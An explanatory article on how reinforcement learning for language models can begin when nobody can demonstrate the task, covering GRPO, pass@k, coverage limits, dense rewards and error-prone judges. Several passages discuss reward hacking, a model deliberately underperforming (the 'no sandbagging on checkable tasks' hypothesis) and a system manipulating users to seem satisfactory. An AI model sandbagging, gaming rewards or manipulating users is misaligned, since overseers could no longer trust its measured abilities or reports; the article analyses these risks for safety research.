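# How reinforcement learning can start when no human can demonstrate the task

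## What reinforcement learning needs and what is missing here

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training makes highly rated attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve their models at mathematics, programming and long tasks with software tools, usually after training them to imitate worked examples. The examples come first because they make early successes likely, and reinforcement can only strengthen successes that the model already produces now and then. When no human can do the task, no one can write those examples, so the first successes have to come from another source.

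### From rewards to a changed model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the general theory becomes simpler for language models. A program that balances a pole on a cart takes many actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. For a language model, the prompt is usually the whole situation and the whole response counts as one action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, sampled from the policy. The *reward* is a number for that attempt, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure.

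One common way of turning rewards into a change in the model compares rollouts with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The trainer samples a group of G rollouts on the same question, scores them, and gives each an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

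Suppose the group has four rollouts and one of them succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The trainer then moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(o_i | q)

where π_θ(o_i | q) is the probability that the policy gives to rollout o_i on question q, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. A positive advantage pushes the probability of a rollout up, and a negative one pushes it down. Working versions limit how far a single update can move a probability, and many add a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

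The mean reward estimates how well the current policy does on the question, so the advantage measures whether a rollout did better than that estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which three of five rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.6, so a correct rollout has an advantage of 0.4. Success is therefore reinforced more strongly on a question the policy usually fails than on one it usually gets right.

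The original formula also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This multiplies the advantage by 2 when half the group succeeds, by about 2.3 when one rollout in four does, and by about 4.1 when one in sixteen does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop the division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, arguing that it distorts training by giving extra weight to questions the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later DeepSeek model, also defines the advantage as the reward minus the group's average, without the division.

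This update gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so if a successful attempt contains a wrong turn and a later correction, the wrong turn becomes more likely too. Only repetition over many groups separates the useful steps from the accidental ones. The update also shifts probability among outputs the policy has produced, without any description of a correct answer. When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out in its account of GRPO.

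### Why imitation usually comes first

A *demonstration* is a worked example of the task. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate demonstrations by raising the probability of each token in the example response, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. This resembles the update above with a fixed positive weight, but the text comes from outside the policy, so SFT can teach a response that the model would almost never have sampled.

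The more ordinary reason to start with SFT is that a model trained only on web text continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example of Lambert's, such a model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about other capitals, whereas after SFT it names Paris. Until a model answers questions, most later stages of training have nothing sensible to score. An early recipe, for OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other models. So even for tasks that people can do, models now often write the demonstrations.

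*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known exception to this order, a model called R1-Zero that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the trainers sampled 16 rollouts. The main reward depended only on whether the final result was correct, and there was a second reward for following the required format. The trainers left out SFT because they thought human examples would limit the model's performance to the level of the examples and keep it from finding ways of reasoning that people do not use. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

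This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations, but it doesn't show that it can work without early successes, since the model already answered correctly about one time in six. Liu and colleagues gave R1-Zero's starting model and five other base models eight attempts at each of a set of mathematics questions, and concluded that all six models found enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to begin.

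Leaving out the demonstrations also made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek began training with a few thousand examples of more readable, conversational reasoning.

### Counting successes and deciding what one is

The usual measure of whether a model ever succeeds is *pass@k*, which *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) defines, for programs, as the probability that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

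pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, pass@100 is about 63%. In practice p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that using the observed success rate in its place gives answers that are too low on average. The standard estimate takes n samples, of which c are correct, and computes the chance that a random choice of k of them includes a correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four samples with one correct, this gives a pass@2 of 0.5, while using the observed success rate gives 0.44.

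All of this requires a way to tell success from failure. A *verifier* is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. It may compare a final answer with a stored one, run a program against test cases, or check a formal proof line by line. A *judge* is a person or a model that estimates quality where no verifier exists. *DeepSeek-V3.2* used both. Fixed rules set the reward for reasoning and agent tasks, and a model graded responses to general requests against criteria written for each prompt. DeepSeek did not use learned judges for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

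### Three situations without a demonstration

"No human can demonstrate the task" covers cases that differ a good deal in what people do have.

In situation (a), people know the answer, but nobody can supply a usable path to it. One problem in *DeepSeek-R1* is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. A trainer with an answer key can score any attempt instantly without having a worked solution. This is a mild case, since a competent mathematician could write one. In harder cases, only the answer key exists, or the recorded solutions skip the steps that the model cannot supply. The verifier is easy to run in either case, but it checks only the final answer.

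In situation (b), nobody knows an answer, but a proposed one can be checked. A result from October 2026 is a clear example. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest distance between every two points of a network with n points. The number of steps in the textbook methods grows as n² for 3SUM and n³ for APSP. Decades of work had brought only savings smaller than any fixed power of n, and a branch of complexity theory used the working hypotheses that no method could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

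Claude, Anthropic's AI model, developed the algorithm behind the result. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it produced the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. The two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. Nobody could have demonstrated such an algorithm beforehand because none existed.

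The result could still be checked by proof. An Anthropic model certified the main results in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. Timing a program would not have settled the matter, because for a billion numbers, n² and n^1.9992 differ by less than 2%, and constant factors could easily outweigh that gain.

Claude had relevant human work to build on, even without a demonstration. Its algorithm adapts a matrix multiplication method that Coppersmith published in 1982, to skip operations needed only for unwanted entries of the result. Reductions that researchers had already proved extend the saving to 3SUM and APSP. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. They describe a single working session of a trained model that had learned to do such work earlier, on other problems, so the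 result is not an example of reinforcement learning getting started on a task that looks impossible.

In situation (c), nobody knows an answer or can reliably check one. An example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) is designing a complicated transit system. Two plans may look equally sensible to engineers, and evidence of which is better comes only years after construction. A trainer can still ask a judge to score a plan, but a high score is weak evidence that the plan is good.

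### The 2018 division of training signals

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where a training signal could come from. Some tasks have an *algorithmic* signal because a program can score the outcome or generate correct behaviour, as with a game of Go. Others have a *human* signal because a person can label an image, show a robot what to do, or judge whether a car was driven well. The rest are "beyond human scale", so a person can neither perform them nor judge someone else's performance. Their examples included economic policy, the security of a large computer network, and advancing the scientific frontier.

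People may be able to judge such tasks in the very long run, for instance by watching economic growth for several years, but Christiano and colleagues considered that feedback too slow to be much use for learning. They expected people to use quick substitutes instead, and warned that a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction, for example, may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the users.

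Situation (c) is the third category in the 2018 paper. Situations (a) and (b) both fall under the algorithmic signal, which the paper treated as trivial to generate. That is fair for scoring, but a program that can score every attempt may still return only zeros. The 2018 division doesn't account for this difficulty because it is based on whether a signal exists, not on whether the policy ever earns any reward. The paper also listed "advancing the scientific frontier" among the tasks out of reach, but the part involving formal proofs now has a verifier, as the 3SUM result shows. Much of the rest, such as deciding which problems deserve the effort, still lacks one.

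### Where first successes can come from

A *seed* is whatever supplies the first successes. It may be an example, a hint, a partial solution or an easier problem, and researchers have tried five sources. A weaker model can write demonstrations for a stronger one to imitate. An AI system with extra help, such as access to the answer or more computing time, can write examples for a model that won't have that help. Trainers can use the model's own attempts, either by keeping the rare successes or by letting the model continue from partial progress. They can also start with easier problems, including ones the model writes, and move towards the hard ones. Finally, people can split the task into parts they can demonstrate or check. This is the idea behind iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed for tasks beyond human scale.

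## Measuring whether there is anything to reinforce

A trainer needs a seed only if the model succeeds too rarely on its own. The first step is therefore to sample the model on the task and count its successes, but the count is easy to misread.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose all G rollouts in a group fail and each gets a reward of 0. The group's mean is also 0, so for every rollout

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) = 0 − 0 = 0

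Every term of Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(o_i | q) is then zero, so the question has no effect on the update. Scoring failures as −1 changes nothing, since −1 − (−1) is also 0. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help either. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, which leaves the advantage at 0. A penalty for drifting from a reference model would still apply, but it only pulls the model back towards the reference.

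In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) counted the groups in two training runs where every answer received the same reward, because all were correct or all were incorrect. These groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch. Generating rollouts took about half of the training time, so a good deal of computing went into groups that had no effect on training.

The *zero-signal region* is the set of problems on which practically every sampled rollout gets the same failing reward. Its boundary depends on the number of rollouts as well as on the model. By the pass@k formula, the chance of at least one success in a group of n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

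| Success rate p | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 128 | n = 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 64.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

At p = 0.001, a group of 32 rollouts contains a success about 3% of the time, and a group of 128 about 12% of the time. Training on a thousand such problems with 32 rollouts each would produce about 30 groups with a success from 32,000 rollouts. That is wasteful, but enough to update the policy. With only one such problem, most training steps would have no success to learn from.

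If a model fails all 128 of its attempts, the standard pass@k estimate is 0 for every k, but the model's true success rate p may still be above zero. A model with p = 0.001 fails all 128 attempts 88% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^128 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 0.023. If the true rate were higher than that, 128 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so p is probably below 2.3%. After n attempts without a success, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such attempts.

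Chance can also make a problem look newly solvable. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that went from no successes in 64 rollouts to at least one. They replayed a stretch of early training twice from the same checkpoint. In one replay, about 120 training problems made this jump, but 116 went from at least one success to none. In the other, the figures were about 118 and 103. A problem with a steady 1% success rate shows no success in 64 attempts about half the time, so it can switch category without any change in the model. Chance probably explains many of these jumps.

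### Simpler reasons for a row of zeros

A fault in the test set-up can also produce a reward of 0, and a trainer should rule that out before looking for a seed. Such a fault can keep the measured success rate at 0 however many attempts the model makes, so more sampling won't reveal it.

An attempt that reaches its token limit before stating an answer scores 0, even if all its reasoning is sound. Zhu and colleagues, for example, capped responses at 3,072 tokens. The trainer can easily check for this problem by counting how many failed attempts reached the limit and rerunning some of them with a higher limit.

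Answer format may also explain the failures. The same experiments asked the model to put its final answer in a box, a common convention that lets a program find it. A model that works out the right number but gives it in an ordinary sentence may get no credit. Reading a few dozen failed attempts, or rescoring them with a program that accepts more formats, will usually reveal this. Examples on easy problems can teach the format, so no one has to demonstrate the hard task.

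The verifier may itself be wrong. It may reject 0.5 when the key has 1/2, stop a correct program for running too long, or compare answers with a faulty key. If there is an answer key, the trainer can test the verifier on answers that ought to pass. If nobody has a solution to the hard problem, the trainer can use solved problems of the same type. The trainer should also test the verifier on some wrong answers, because one that accepts everything gives every attempt the same reward, just as one that rejects everything does.

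p depends on the prompt, the sampling temperature and the available tools as well as the model. Clearer instructions, a few worked examples of easier problems or access to a calculator may raise it from almost zero to a few per cent. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which covers reinforcement learning on a range of base models, lists reward design, data difficulty and the models' own abilities as factors that affect the result. A model that underperforms on purpose would also produce a flat reward, and none of these checks is designed to catch that.

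### Coverage and the cost of sampling

If the zeros remain after these checks, the likely explanation is low *coverage*, meaning that the starting model gives very little probability to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyze how coverage affects the amount of computation reinforcement learning needs in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*

In their setting a learner can draw a response from the model and can ask for the reward of a response, and they count the two separately. The goal is a policy with a high average reward minus a penalty, β times its divergence from the starting model. Call the best policy under this objective π* and the starting model π_ref. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any response:

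C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

If the starting model gives the only good response a probability of one in a million, and π* gives it one half, C is 500,000. This is roughly how many responses a learner must draw from the starting model before it sees a high reward by chance. (A high C therefore means poor coverage.)

Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any learner needs is at least of the order of

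min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The exponential term is there because the penalty limits how far π* can move. With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.1, π* can't raise any response's probability by more than a factor of about 22,000.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. A learner can find this response by sampling from the starting model, which takes about C draws. It can also change the model's parameters and sample from the result, but this helps only if the new parameters point almost exactly towards the hidden response. The share of directions that do so shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, so finding one by trial is no more efficient. The only other option under the theorem is to request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for all but very short text.

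Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that reduces the number of reward requests. It draws many responses but requests rewards mainly for those that differ enough from the ones it has already scored. The number of requests no longer grows with C, although the number of samples still does. This would help where scoring is slow or expensive, as with human grading or long formal checks. Foster and colleagues also show that some changes to the training objective can't achieve the same thing. Under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, no method that explores only with policies of the trained form can keep both reward requests and computing time low. In practice, changing the objective to encourage variety, as entropy bonuses and pass@k objectives do, has also failed to get training started on hard problems.

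Exploring a response piece by piece can take much less computation. Suppose π* gives each token in a 20-token answer twice the probability that the model does. The ratio is 2 at each step, but 2^20, or about a million, for the whole answer. A second algorithm's computation depends on the ratio for a single step. It must be able to resume from partial responses, and it assumes that π* has the same simple step-by-step form as the model, which makes the value of a partial response predictable from its features.

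These results are for linear softmax policies, which are roughly equivalent to training only the last layer of a network. Foster and colleagues expect the lower bounds to matter beyond that case, but their algorithms don't apply directly, and they leave efficient exploration with general networks as an open problem.

### The base model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) find a related limit for the family of methods that includes GRPO. In their model, an answer has N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and the reward is 1 only if every token is right. A uniform random guess therefore succeeds with probability k^−N.

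On prompts where the starting model gives the correct answer a probability of α, a version of policy-gradient training can reach a success rate of 1 − ε with a number of reward queries that grows roughly as

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

Here γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. An α of 1% causes no difficulty, but an α near k^−N makes the first term enormous.

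The average error over all prompts depends on the ones with the worst coverage. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe these with a *likelihood quantile*, Q(ε). A share ε of the prompts have a correct-answer probability of Q(ε) or less. In the worst case, getting the average error below ε takes at least about 1/(Q(ε)γ²) queries. If the starting model is no better than a uniform guesser on 10% of prompts and does reasonably well on the rest, reinforcement learning might bring the error down to 20% with relatively few queries, but reaching 5% could take on the order of k^N queries. In one of their simulations, k is 32 and N is 128, so k^N has 193 digits.

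In the worst case, more supervised training beforehand doesn't remove the difficulty. Lifting Q(ε) above the level of guessing takes about as many labelled examples as reaching an error of ε by supervised training alone. By the time the starting model is good enough for the rewards to help with the hardest prompts, little error is left. This is the "base model barrier" in the paper's title.

Rewarding individual steps avoids this problem. Suppose the learner finds out after each token whether the answer so far is correct. Even a uniform guesser then needs only about k tries for each token, or about N × k in all, which is 4,096 in the simulation. Similarly, a combination lock with five ten-digit dials has 100,000 combinations, but if each dial clicked at its right digit, 50 tries would be enough to open it.

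The simulation's results matched the theory's predictions. For four of the 32 prompt types, the probability of a correct answer started below 10^−12. Training with a reward for the whole answer raised none of these four probabilities after sampling about four million responses. Training with step-by-step rewards raised their average.

The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sampled Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and its base version 64 times each on 500 mathematics problems. Neither model solved the hardest problems in any sample, which they take as a sign that later training hadn't enabled the model to solve problems the base version couldn't. But 64 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%, so later training could have raised the rate considerably on some of these problems without the test detecting it.

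The theorems apply to a linear model with fixed features, one correct answer per prompt and a clear margin between right and wrong tokens. Most real problems have many acceptable solutions, and each adds to coverage. Training on problems the model can solve may also raise its success rate on related ones it can't. The lower bounds show only that this improvement isn't guaranteed.

The escape also depends on accurate step-by-step rewards, and it is not yet known when a learner can acquire these efficiently. If people know a solution, they can give credit for reaching parts of it. If nobody does, a proof checker can still confirm that each step is valid, but a valid step may not bring the learner closer to a solution.

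### Changing coverage on purpose

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of coverage by changing it with SFT before reinforcement learning. One task was to produce an exact line from a film. They raised coverage by training a model on film quotations, with the target line making up 20% of the examples, and lowered it by training the model away from the line until the line almost never appeared. They then gave a reward of 1 only when a response contained the exact line, with a length penalty to discourage rambling. The table gives the share of responses containing the line before and after reinforcement learning.

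| Model | Coverage raised | Unmodified | Coverage lowered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Each figure comes from 10,000 samples, so a zero means the true success rate is probably below 0.03%. No model that started at zero learned anything. The largest model started at zero even without suppression, so size did not guarantee coverage. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line almost perfectly.

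The other task was a single problem from the 2025 AIME: count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 (the answer is 117). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training and 10.2% afterwards. Training brought the success rate to 85.9% when coverage had first been raised to 26.6%, but left it at zero when coverage had first been lowered to zero.

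These experiments are good evidence that coverage matters, because Clay and colleagues changed it directly. The experiments don't establish a threshold that applies across tasks, since a starting rate of 3.5% was enough for the film line, but 3.9% led to only a modest gain on the mathematics problem.

Clay and colleagues also tried denser rewards. For the film line, they gave a response more credit the fewer edits it needed to match the target, and Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to nearly 50%. For the mathematics problem, another language model judged responses and gave partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results. The unmodified model then rose from 3.9% to 92.2%.

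They conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model practically never produces. Their numbers support a weaker claim, because in both successes the model already solved the task occasionally. The mathematics model with suppressed coverage earned more partial credit during training but still solved the problem in none of 128 attempts. Dense rewards have also failed on a graph-search task. The five intermediate results came from a known solution, so this method can't be used when nobody has one.

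In another experiment, they trained models with random rewards between 0 and 1. These rewards produce non-zero advantages because they vary within a group, but they carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved at mathematics when all the training prompts were mathematical. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing tendency to answer such questions correctly, which the random updates strengthened. OLMo 3, an openly documented model, did not benefit in this way, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 86% to about 32% after similar training. A rising score therefore does not prove that the model is learning the task from the reward. A short run with random rewards gives a baseline for comparison.

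### Trying to learn from failures alone

Since an all-wrong group produces no update, a natural idea is to give it one by penalising every rollout. A short calculation gives the size of the effect. The average of ∇ log π_θ(o | q) over a policy's own rollouts is always zero, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. Let g_s be the average over successful rollouts and g_f the average over failed ones. Then

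p · g_s + (1 − p) · g_f = 0

and a penalty of size c on every failure moves the policy, on average, by

−c · g_f = c · p/(1 − p) · g_s

This is the right direction, since g_s points towards the successes. But the push is proportional to p, so it is zero when p = 0. At p = 0.001, it is about a thousandth as strong as a reward of size c on an actual success, and random differences between rollouts easily hide it.

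Le and colleagues propose a more selective penalty in a method they call RL-ZVP, for reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts. It uses the *entropy* H_t at each token, a measure of how undecided the model was about what to write next. In an all-wrong group, token t of rollout i gets the advantage

A_i,t = −α (max_k H_i,k − H_i,t)

where the maximum is over the tokens of that rollout and α is a small constant. Tokens the model chose with confidence get the largest penalties. Those where it was undecided get small ones, in order to keep other lines of reasoning open. In an all-correct group each token gets a positive advantage, α·H_i,t. Groups with mixed results follow ordinary GRPO.

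Le and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. Average accuracy was 33.9% for the smaller model, against 31.1% with GRPO, and 55.1% for the larger one, against 49.9%. These gains combine the effects of all-wrong and all-correct groups. To separate them, Le and colleagues reran the smaller model and averaged the results over three benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
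| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 46.79% |
| RL-ZVP, all-wrong groups only | 47.25% |
| RL-ZVP, all-correct groups only | 47.75% |
| RL-ZVP, both, with equal weights for all tokens | 46.88% |
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.90% |

All-wrong groups alone added less than half a percentage point, and on one of the three benchmarks the result was slightly below GRPO's. The method was also sensitive to α, and doubling or halving the best value lowered accuracy by about two to three points. The larger model may have gained more from its failures. It solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch at first, and RL-ZVP avoided the early drop in accuracy seen with GRPO. But Le and colleagues didn't test the effect of all-wrong groups separately at that size.

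*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper from a different team, tests RL-ZVP on a small Qwen3.5 model. Training with RL-ZVP raised the model's score on text benchmarks from 25.2 to 29.0, compared with 28.1 for a method that imitated a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions. Neither result shows how much all-wrong groups contributed.

When every attempt in a group fails, RL-ZVP can only push the model away from what it just tried, adjusting the push for how confident the model was. This may raise the probability of a good answer that was already fairly likely. But RL-ZVP can't identify that answer, because entropy, its measure of confidence, doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others, and the most likely ones tend to gain most. If those are also wrong, the model becomes more likely to give a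 different wrong answer.

Zhu and colleagues look for more information in the failed rollouts. In their data, failed rollouts on problems that the model later solved had more of their uncertainty near the beginning. When every rollout in a group is wrong, they therefore compare the uncertainty in the first fifth of each response with that of the whole response, and give the heaviest penalty to the rollouts with the most relative early uncertainty. They reason that the policy is easiest to redirect there. RL-ZVP does nearly the opposite at the level of single tokens, penalising uncertain tokens less.

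With this ranking, pass@256 on the 2024 AIME rose from 70% under GRPO to 80%, a difference of three problems out of 30. With a small uniform penalty instead, pass@8 on the same test was about 27 points below the ranked version's and well below GRPO's, as expected if uniform penalties add mostly noise. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark meant to test whether training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, pass@256 was 35.9% for the ranked version and 33.7% for GRPO, but the untrained model scored higher than both, at 39.8%. Results on a Llama model were mixed. Zhu and colleagues caution that when a model rarely comes near a correct solution, early uncertainty may not be enough to identify the useful failures.

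## Deciding what counts as success

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, so when every attempt scores zero, the trainer has to decide what to reward before looking for a first success to build on. A more generous reward will produce some nonzero scores, but it may do so by rewarding failures.

### Binary, graded and judged rewards

A binary reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, such as when a program checks an answer against an answer key. A graded reward gives credit for partial success, such as the share of tests that a program passes. A judged reward comes from a person or model that estimates quality, and it can be a pass-or-fail verdict or a score.

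In situation (a), where people know the answer but have no usable path to it, the answer key supplies a binary reward. If fragments of a solution have been recorded, they allow a graded reward, as did the five intermediate results that Clay and colleagues used. In situation (b), where nobody knows an answer but people can check a proposed one, a proof checker gives a binary reward. The goal in some open problems is to find the best value of a quantity, such as the shortest running time, and a program can then grade each attempt even if nobody knows the best possible value. TTT-Discover, described in a later section, trains on these grades. In situation (c), where nobody can reliably check an answer, only judged rewards are available.

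Graded rewards help when the success rate is near zero because they can distinguish between attempts that all fail. If four rollouts score 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, their mean is 0.25 and the last one gets an advantage of 0.35, although none of them solves the problem. This is useful only if a higher score means the attempt is closer to a solution, which isn't always true, since a program can pass nine tests out of ten with a method that could never pass the tenth.

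Verifiers make mistakes too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of programming tasks in which at least one wrong solution passed in 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and finds that programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while model judges lean towards accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model doing the same job wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2%. Even Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

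### Whether a checkable task is a trainable one

An optimistic view of situations (a) and (b) is that people can train a model on any task they can check. AI safety researchers discuss a version of this view called "no sandbagging on checkable tasks", where *sandbagging* means performing below one's ability, deliberately or not. The hypothesis is that if a model is capable of a task, and people can check whether it has done the task, then existing training methods can get the model to do it, with rare exceptions. The hypothesis does not cover wildly superhuman models. If it is true, people could measure a model's dangerous abilities and get useful work from it even if its aims conflicted with theirs.

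The argument for the hypothesis is that the model's parameters already contain the ability and the check supplies a training signal, so training will strengthen any small change that makes success more likely. But this works only after the model has succeeded at least once. Suppose the task is to break into a test computer and nobody knows how. If the model never produces a successful attack, the trainer has nothing to reward, whether the model is holding back or gives the right approach a tiny probability. If people knew how to carry out the attack, they could demonstrate it and use SFT. The hypothesis is therefore much safer to rely on for tasks that people can perform than for tasks they can only check.

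The film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how wide this gap can be. Qwen2-7B produced the target line in 3.5% of its attempts and then learned it almost perfectly. After they trained the same model to avoid the line, it learned nothing from an equally reliable check. That training may have destroyed the ability instead of hiding it, so the result is not a clear counterexample.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that failing on purpose is risky for a model, because it can't be sure that people lack a demonstration. If they have one, they can use SFT to change the model in ways it wants to avoid. That risk might deter deliberate failure, but the deterrent would be the model's uncertainty, not the reward. It also wouldn't help a model that fails because of low coverage, which is the more common problem.

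### A faulty judge near zero success

Suppose a model gets 0.1% of its attempts right, and a judge rewards all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the judge rewards the 100 right ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 2% of the rewarded attempts are right.

In general, if p is the success rate, τ the share of right attempts that the judge passes and f the share of wrong ones, the share of accepted attempts that are right is

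τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this the precision ceiling. If a system samples many attempts and submits one that the judge accepts, its success rate approaches this ceiling, and more sampling can't raise the rate above it. The table gives the ceiling for a judge that passes every right attempt.

| Success rate p | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
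| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Most accepted attempts are correct only if the judge's false-positive rate is below the model's success rate. A judge that works well for ordinary grading can therefore be almost useless for finding a model's first successes.

This matters most when a trainer filters the model's attempts and uses the accepted ones as seeds for SFT. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted attempts in the same proportions, one round raises its success rate from 0.1% to 2%. The effect of further rounds depends on the kind of error. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of passing each wrong attempt, every round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 20, and the success rate rises from 2% to 29% and then 89%. But if the judge always passes the same wrong answers, the only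 mistakes left after the first round are ones it passes, so the success rate stays at 2%.

Real judges are often closer to the second case. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. If three judges made independent errors and all had to accept an answer, the share of right answers among those accepted would rise from 2% to 89%, but judges that make the same mistakes would raise it much less. A majority vote among judges can lower the ceiling if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Iyengar found this on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

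A judge that takes little effort to run can still reduce the number of attempts that a better judge has to check. A person checking by hand would look through about 1,000 raw attempts to find a right one, but only about 51 accepted ones. The second check should use a different method from the first, such as running a program that the first judge only read. Without a second check, the accepted attempts in this example would make very poor demonstrations, because most of them would be wrong.

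If reinforcement learning uses the same judge and the policy's success rate is 0.1%, a group of 32 rollouts has about a 3% chance of containing a correct attempt, but an 81% chance of containing a wrong attempt that the judge passes. Many groups that would cause no update under a perfect verifier therefore push the policy towards wrong answers.

If the errors are random, these pushes cancel on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives, for an idealised version of GRPO, that the direction of learning depends on the sign of J = τ − f. Here J is 0.95, so the policy should improve. But the same equation shows that the speed of learning depends on the square of the success rate when that rate is near zero. With this judge, the policy improves almost 28,000 times more slowly at a success rate of 0.1% than at 50%, so the noise in a real run could easily hide the improvement.

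Errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) changed rewards on a fixed set of rollouts and compared the resulting updates with the correct one. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards left the expected direction of the update unchanged. When they flipped 20% by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29 (1 would mean the same direction). At about 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. They used only groups with both right and wrong attempts, so this tolerance of random errors may not extend to problems that the model almost never solves.

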